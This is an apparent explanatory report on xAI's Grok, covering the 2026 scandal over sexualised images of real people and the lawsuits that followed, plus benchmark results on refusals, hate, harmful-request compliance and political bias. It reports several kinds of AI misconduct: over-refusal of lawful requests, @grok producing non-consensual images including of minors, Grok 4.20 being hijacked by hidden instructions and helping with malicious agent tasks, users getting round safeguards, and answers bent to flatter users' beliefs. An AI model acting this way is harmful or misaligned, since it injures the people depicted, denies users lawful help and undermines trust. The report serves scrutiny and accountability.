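Musk first responded by joining in. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. Conger and colleagues date the surge of interest to those posts. He also reposted a picture of Bill Gates in a bikini, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. These were jokes about himself and another famous man, and they don't show that he approved of what users were doing to private individuals, but they advertised the feature to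 his many followers while the abuse was under way.

In the first days of January, @grok posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) and other news reports quoted the post, but a chatbot's post is doubtful evidence of what its maker knew or was doing. When reporters asked xAI, it replied "legacy media lies". According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson then warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". When Britain's prime minister raised the possibility of banning X, Musk said on 10 January that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship", using his argument about political refusals to defend a product that was undressing people without their consent.

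xAI imposed its restrictions in stages. On 8 January it limited image requests to @grok to paying subscribers. It said this would make abusers accountable, presumably because a subscriber is easier to identify. On 14 January it announced that @grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) adds that xAI promised to block such content by location wherever local law forbids it. The same day, Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. That denial is narrower than it sounds, since the Center had counted sexualised images and most of the public complaints concerned bikinis and underwear.

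The January rules partly worked. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rules did not cover the app or the website, which kept producing sexual content. In March, xAI restricted image generation on the app and website to subscribers too.

### Permissiveness as a selling point

xAI had sold sexual content as a feature before the scandal. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy" mode to Grok's image and video tool, designed to produce material that most rivals prohibit. Consumer groups wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to ask for an investigation. Their letter, which EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) joined, observed that Spicy mode did not work on photographs that users uploaded. If xAI ever lifted that limit, the groups warned,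 it "would unleash a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes". So at that stage xAI did distinguish between inventing a nude figure and undressing a real person. By December @grok was sexualising photographs of real people for anyone who asked.

The state of Virginia, which sued in November 2026, also relies on the promise in Grok's launch post to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. This is weaker evidence than Grok's published system prompt, because in 2023 the phrase referred to questions and xAI had no image generator. According to the complaint, the system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply someone underage. These instructions make some sense as a remedy for over-refusal, since people do call adult women girls. But leaning towards compliance is a poor choice when a mistake can produce an abusive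 image of a child, which is much worse than denying an adult user one picture.

The surge also increased traffic to X. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. No court has tested that suspicion, and record engagement does not prove that anyone planned the abuse.

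Customers' complaints show what some subscribers thought they were buying. For *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, Novak (2026) requested the Federal Trade Commission's complaints about Grok under freedom of information law. The agency had 873 and released 153. Many were about the difficulty of cancelling a subscription, but several paying users objected to the new restrictions. A subscriber in Minnesota wrote in May 2026 that Grok had begun to block video requests identical to ones it had fulfilled weeks earlier, and called this "a bait and switch". A Texan complained in April of trouble making explicit deepfakes and asked for "everything completely uncensored". A writer in New Jersey reported that Grok now refused to write a kidnapping scene and lectured the user on morality, which sounds like ordinary over-refusal.

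Others had the opposite complaint. One said that Grok had produced disturbing pictures unprompted, including one of a child being harmed. Novak could not verify any of the complaints, and people who write to a regulator are not a fair sample of customers. But the complaints do show that tightening the safeguards had a commercial cost, because some customers had paid for a product without them.

In public, however, X claimed in January to have "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Baltimore's lawsuit, filed in March, alleges that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*. The government lawsuits in America are based on the gap between such statements and the product, and most rely on laws against misleading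 consumers.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok for a few weeks in January, and Britain, France, India and others opened inquiries or issued warnings. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to xAI. They wanted it to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete those it had made, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, lists the signatories. They include Utah, Oklahoma and Wyoming, so it would be hard to dismiss the letter as progressive hostility to Musk. The attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume of images, but asked for assurance that the measures would last.

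The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that X had to assess Grok, either as part of X or as a related system, though X could argue that it is a separate service. Canada has gone further than the EU, with its privacy commissioner finding in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

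People shown in the images also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in mid-January (Delouya, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in federal court in California on 16 March, accusing xAI of knowingly serving paedophiles for profit (Berg, 2026, *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*). Baltimore sued on 24 March, the largest city to have done so, according to Stempel (2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*).

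On 14 July the company, by then called SpaceXAI, filed a lawsuit of its own against a user who, it alleges, turned innocent photographs into child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Maruf's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* describes this as one of the first such suits by a technology company.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXAI (under its newest name, SpaceX Super Intelligence) on 23 November. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) notes that both attorneys general are Democrats and that both suits draw heavily on press investigations. Virginia also alleges that X's January statements about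 its new limits were deceptive, because the app and website still produced the images. It says the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways round the limits. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

New Mexico's suit, filed on 1 December, names Musk personally. In its 83-page complaint, the state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, including real children, without their consent. The state seeks $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act and wants the defendants to surrender their profits, as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports from the official release.

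### What is established and what is alleged

Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, and xAI restricted the feature only after a public outcry. Nobody seriously disputes those facts, but people disagree about what the company knew beforehand and what it intended.

New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making abusive material. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports the complaint's further claim that management dismissed or ignored the warnings. This is the most damaging accusation against Musk himself, and no court has yet ruled on it. The state's release gives no dates for the warnings, and one in early 2025 would be far worse for the company than one in January 2026. The claims that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material, and on photographs from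 X without notice or consent, are also unproven.

There is also evidence apart from those warnings that xAI could have foreseen the abuse. The consumer groups had predicted it in writing months earlier, and people had noticed @grok removing women's clothes in photographs as early as May 2025. There are signs of neglect too. Internal documents reported by the Washington Post, which Vergnolle cites, suggest that Grok's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. That would be a tiny team for a service with tens of millions of users, though understaffing would not show that xAI decided to allow abuse.

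### Who is responsible

SpaceXAI's defence is that the people who make the images are to blame. In its statement on the November suits, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse its tool. It also said it reports offenders to the police and wants them prosecuted. This defence has considerable merit. Nobody holds a camera maker liable for what its customers photograph, and it is Grok's users who pick the victim and ask for the image. Some of them also worked hard to get round Grok's limits.

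But @grok created these images and posted them from its own account, which a camera doesn't do. Many of the early users got them by asking in plain words. Virginia's complaint says that most major developers design their products to refuse such requests, though this is a litigant's claim about its opponent's rivals, and dedicated "nudifying" tools did exist elsewhere. Better evidence that xAI could have refused is that @grok stopped fulfilling most of the requests once xAI changed the rules on 14 January. Punishing users is still necessary, but it happens after the victim has been harmed, whereas a refusal would have prevented the image from being made.

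Musk's case against political refusals does not cover these requests either. When a chatbot declines to write a satirical verse about a president, the user who wanted it loses out. A sexualised image harms the person in the photograph, who is identifiable and never agreed to take part. A woman cannot answer a fake nude of herself with a better argument, as she could an offensive opinion.

Much of the material is also illegal. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws against helping to create or publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and against images of minors in real or simulated sexual conduct. Some of the bikini pictures of adults probably fall outside such laws, and a picture of a head of government in a bikini may be legitimate satire. A rule that protected private individuals and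 children would still have allowed such satire. xAI's launch post had promised to empower users "subject to the law", so refusing the illegal requests would have been consistent with that promise.

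## What Grok refuses and what it answers when tested

Tests of how readily Grok complies use two kinds of request, those for contested speech and those that could lead to serious harm. Fulfilling 98% of the first kind is a good result, but fulfilling even 5% of the second is a bad one. A model can do well on both only if it can tell them apart. Nearly all of these tests use text alone, so they would not have revealed that Grok would edit photographs to undress people.

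### Contested speech

SpeechMap, a donation-funded volunteer project, asks models to write things many people would object to, including criticism of governments, satire and arguments for controversial moral positions. A second model judges each reply as complete, evasive or a denial. The score is the share of complete replies, so evasions count against a model as much as open refusals do. SpeechMap has collected 569,000 replies from 269 models, or about 2,100 per model, and 64% of all replies were complete.

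Most Grok models have completed more than 90% of SpeechMap's requests. In April 2025 Grok 3 completed 96.2%, compared with 71.3% for the average model, and Grok 4 later reached 98%. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that xAI released in September 2025, completed about 78%. After SpeechMap published that result, someone at xAI asked it to retest the model because the company had rewritten the system prompt to reduce refusals. The score rose to 94.1% when the model was set to reason before replying and to 97.9% when it was not.

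The wording of a prompt had therefore caused Grok to refuse nearly a fifth of the requests. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), when programmers used the model, xAI added a fixed opening that reminded the model of the company's safety policy on crime and weapons. If xAI rewrote that text, then a warning against helping criminals had also caused Grok to refuse requests for lawful speech. xAI ran its published tests on requests involving serious harm before the release, so they do not show whether the new wording weakened those refusals too.

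Grok 4.20, the model that Musk promoted as "BASED" in February 2026, scored 98.2% with reasoning but only 62.6% without it, slightly below the average for all replies in the collection. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model's behaviour only in reasoning mode. The low score pulled down xAI's average, and the French company Mistral took first place among developers. Mistral had been close for some time, and its Mistral 3 Large had already scored a tenth of a point higher than Grok 4. Google, whose Gemini Musk has called "woke", was third.

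Anthropic ranked 20th, with an average of 39%, which supports Musk's complaint about refusals by at least one major rival. But chatbots other than Grok will write contested material.

SpeechMap now uses a Grok model to judge replies, including those from other Grok models, which is a possible source of bias. It first used OpenAI's GPT-4o, then switched to Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because that cut the cost of judging a model from $9.91 to 66 cents. When the project rejudged its old data with the new model, about 5% of the verdicts changed, mostly into or out of the evasive category, and the overall share of complete replies moved by less than a fifth of a point. Some models' scores changed more, with Claude Haiku 4.5 losing six points and an old Microsoft model gaining more than ten. Shifts of that size matter for close contests such as Grok against Mistral, but they cannot explain the gap of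 nearly 60 points between Grok and Anthropic. Grok also led under the OpenAI judge.

A more serious limit is that SpeechMap measures whether a model wrote what the user asked for, not whether it was true. A model that complied with every request would score 100%, but the project does not treat that as the goal and presents its scores as a way to follow trends.

An academic ranking also put Grok first. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed eight developers' policies and gave their models more than 500 prompts asking for arguments and social media posts from particular viewpoints. *That Violates My Policies* gives Grok 4 a perfect score on contentious social and political prompts. *New Report* (2025) lists GPT-5 second, Claude Sonnet 4 third and Mistral Medium 3.1 sixth, with the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek at the bottom. The two rankings match on Grok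 but differ sharply on Claude and Mistral. They tested different versions, and the think tank also looked at company policies, so only Grok's position is reasonably secure.

The think tank found that outright refusals had become rare by October 2025. Models also failed to comply in subtler ways. When researchers at Princeton asked for posts opposing a given view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A user would probably find that more annoying than a refusal, and a test that counted only refusals would miss it.

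### Hate and extremism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, expects chatbots to detect and counter antisemitism as well as be willing to answer. For ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. The chats covered anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist claims and extremist narratives, and the researchers tried to behave like ordinary users rather than people trying to break the model. Swindle reports in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* that Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

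ADL gives models credit for recognising and rebutting hateful or false claims, as well as for declining to promote them. The models did worst when researchers asked them to summarise documents. For example, ADL marked them down for setting out the case that Jews control the financial system without rebutting it or indicating that the theory was harmful. SpeechMap would count such a reply as complete. Grok's high score on SpeechMap and low score from ADL may therefore both come partly from its habit of supplying what the user requested and adding nothing.

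Whether that habit is a fault depends on the request. Somebody who asks for a summary of a pamphlet may be studying it and not need a lecture, and unrequested lectures are much of what Musk's customers dislike about other chatbots. But Musk has promised a truth-seeking AI, and a model that repeats Holocaust denial without correcting it fails by that standard, whether or not one accepts the ADL's standard.

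The ADL's definitions are also open to dispute. It counts hostility to Zionism as a form of antisemitism, but many people, including some Jews, disagree when the target is Israel's policies or its founding idea. A model could therefore lose points in that category for writing contested political speech. That objection doesn't apply to classic slanders, such as the claim that Jews control the media, which most models handled better than the anti-Zionist and extremist material. Grok's overall score of 21 combines all three categories, so it doesn't measure how antisemitic Grok is. It also doesn't show that Grok would still praise Hitler, since the tests began after xAI had dealt with the posts of July 2025. But according to Swindle, France, where Holocaust denial is a crime, opened an investigation in November 2025 after Grok promoted it in French.

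### Serious-harm requests in the company's own tests

Most of the evidence on serious harm comes from xAI itself. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company admitted that earlier Grok models had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". They were also easy to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they read. xAI had promised in the launch post for these models to work on safeguards against malicious use.

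The card also introduced a rule that Grok 4 should decline requests showing clear intent to do something that threatens severe, imminent harm to others, such as violent crime, the sexual exploitation of children, fraud or hacking. xAI reasoned that a model has little context and often cannot tell malice from curiosity. Under this rule, Grok can tell a novelist how a poison works but should refuse to help a man who says he wants to poison his wife. xAI put the rule in the system prompt and added filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child abuse material.

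A month later xAI listed twelve prohibited activities for Grok 4 Fast, including terrorism, ransomware and making explosives. The list did not include sexualising photographs of adults without their consent, which @grok began doing on a huge scale three months later. It covers the drugs in Schedule I of American law, such as heroin, but not Schedule II drugs such as cocaine, which Musk's 2023 screenshot showed Grok explaining how to make.

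xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adds heightened safeguards for requests that could lead to mass violence or weapons of mass destruction. It makes an exception for vetted users, and another for information that anyone can easily find, including through an internet search. Musk had defended the cocaine answer in much the same way. The second exception is reasonable for single facts, but a model can also save a criminal the work of finding, checking and combining them.

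The table shows how often each model complied with requests it should have refused. AgentHarm is a public benchmark in which the model has software tools and is told to carry out a malicious task, such as fraud. Where a card gives results for two modes, the table shows both.

| Model and date of card | Harmful chat requests | AgentHarm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0% | 8% and 10% |
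| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 7% and 5% | 14% and 4% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 1.1% | Not given |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | Not given |

The first two zeros came from English prompts only. xAI had described a test in six languages, but it disclosed in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that it had left out the other five by mistake. When tested in all six, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the harmful requests. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the error, which outsiders could hardly have found because the company wrote the prompts and had another model grade the replies.

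The rise from zero to about 1% may reflect harder questions rather than a weaker model. The original requests for Grok 4 all had clear intent, while SpaceXAI describes the intent of those it used for Grok 4.5 as ranging from clear to well hidden.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states the aim as refusing requests with clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries", a phrase xAI had first used for Grok 4.1. To teach the difference, it trained the model on examples that reason about the refusal policy, and then rewarded it for handling both harmless and harmful requests correctly. This is the most defensible version of Musk's position turned into a training method, and in ordinary chat it seems to have worked. Even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Grok 4.20 answered at most 2% of the harmful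 requests.

Grok 4.20 did much worse when it had tools to act with. It carried out 30% of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, about twice as many as Grok 4. On another benchmark, hidden instructions hijacked it in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI also ran an automated audit in which some system prompts encouraged misuse. With those prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of scenarios, up from 16% for Grok 4, which xAI called a side effect of better obedience to system prompts. Such obedience had already contributed to a failure in July 2025, when three lines of old instructions helped turn @grok antisemitic. SpaceXAI left AgentHarm out of its next two model cards, so they do not show whether it fixed the problem.

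Grok 4.6 was stricter than Grok 4.5 in most respects. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 gives a compliance rate of 1.1% on harmful requests, and its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 gives 0.93%. Both models refused every request in the child safety test. Compliance under the company's standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. On StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of forbidden requests that the company did not write, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, which is still low. The public benchmark may be a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks, because developers naturally fix the ones they already know about.

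SpaceXAI also tested Grok on hacking requests that the company thinks a model should refuse. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of them, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refused none of the harmless tasks. Musk's company was now advertising that its model refused more of these requests than its competitors did. However, it designed the benchmark and chose which borderline requests to include, and rivals may disagree about which ones a model should refuse.

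At release, neither Grok 4.5 nor Grok 4.6 was available in the consumer apps or on X, so their model cards describe a product for programmers and offices. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers something closer to what the public was using that January. The organisation, which rates media and technology for families, tested the Grok app, the website and @grok. It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" because of safety failures, poor age checks and failing content moderation. It assessed the whole product that the app stores offered to teenagers, including images and AI companions, so a low rate of harmful text replies would not have resolved most of its concerns.

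### Requests that hide their purpose

The clear-intent rule has a gap, because a competent criminal won't state his intent. LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, tested for this with a benchmark that mixes routine biological tasks with 46 dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research. The hazard may be in an attached data file or hidden by a misleading file name. A model that relies on words like "pathogen" will block the routine work and miss the real threats, so models have to inspect the data.

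Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks, SpaceXAI reported in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). No other model in the test scored above 50% on both measures. In the company's own test of openly dangerous biology questions, Grok had refused every one. The difference suggests that its safeguards are strong against openly dangerous requests but much weaker against disguised ones.

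LatchBio combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model that refused every hazardous request but completed only 10% of the routine work would score 18%, so a developer cannot get a high score by refusing everything. The formula also weights failures to refuse and failures to help equally. SpaceXAI likewise considers the risk of over-refusal "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", because a model that blocks routine biology could delay the detection of an outbreak.

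SpaceXAI is right that over-refusal in medicine can lead to deaths, but a single mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a single mistaken answer could. A scientist who is refused can usually rephrase the question or use another tool, whereas an engineered pathogen could kill a great many people. Over-refusals would have to be far more numerous, or happen at critical moments, to do comparable harm, and the company offers no estimate of either.

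SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 three weeks later, on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company claimed record scores on LatchBio's benchmark and on its own hacking benchmark.

### Whether answering more means answering neutrally

xAI's measure of political slant, which it calls "soft bias", uses pairs of questions that swap the two sides. One pair asks whether conservatives are more violent than liberals, and then whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Suppose Grok cites the same casualty figures both times, but answers the first question with "the evidence is overwhelming" and the second with "both sides have extremists". The facts match and the tone does not. A judge model compares the two replies and gives the pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. The final score is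 the average over all pairs.

xAI gave Grok 4 a score of 0.36. Grok 4 Fast got 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. An average of 0.79 is possible only if at least 58% of the pairs received the worst mark, because even if every other pair scored 0.5, a smaller share would give a lower average. Yet both models completed more than 90% of SpeechMap's requests once xAI had rewritten Grok 4 Fast's prompt. Two models with similar willingness to answer differed greatly in how evenly they did so, which is good evidence that fewer refusals do not bring neutrality with them.

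The soft-bias measure does not record which side the model favoured. It would also give a perfect score to a model that refused both questions in the same words or repeated the same falsehood in the same tone. On some topics the evidence favours one side, including political violence, the subject of Musk's complaint about Grok in June 2025. An accurate model then has to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, which a careless judge could mistake for bias. xAI reported no soft-bias scores for rival models, so readers cannot tell from its figures whether Grok is more slanted than ChatGPT or Claude.

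A related test suggests that flattery, as well as ideology, affects Grok's answers. xAI took questions from real conversations and added opposite beliefs, so that one user thinks aliens exist and another thinks they don't. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. A model that adapts to its users this often can seem unbiased to both conservatives and liberals while telling them different things.

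xAI published no political bias score for Grok 4.1 or Grok 4.20. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI introduced a measure called "epistemic bias", which also compares replies to opposing versions of a question but counts opinions where the model should have stayed neutral. The rate was 20.4%. The company's next card, for Grok 4.6, has no bias score at all.
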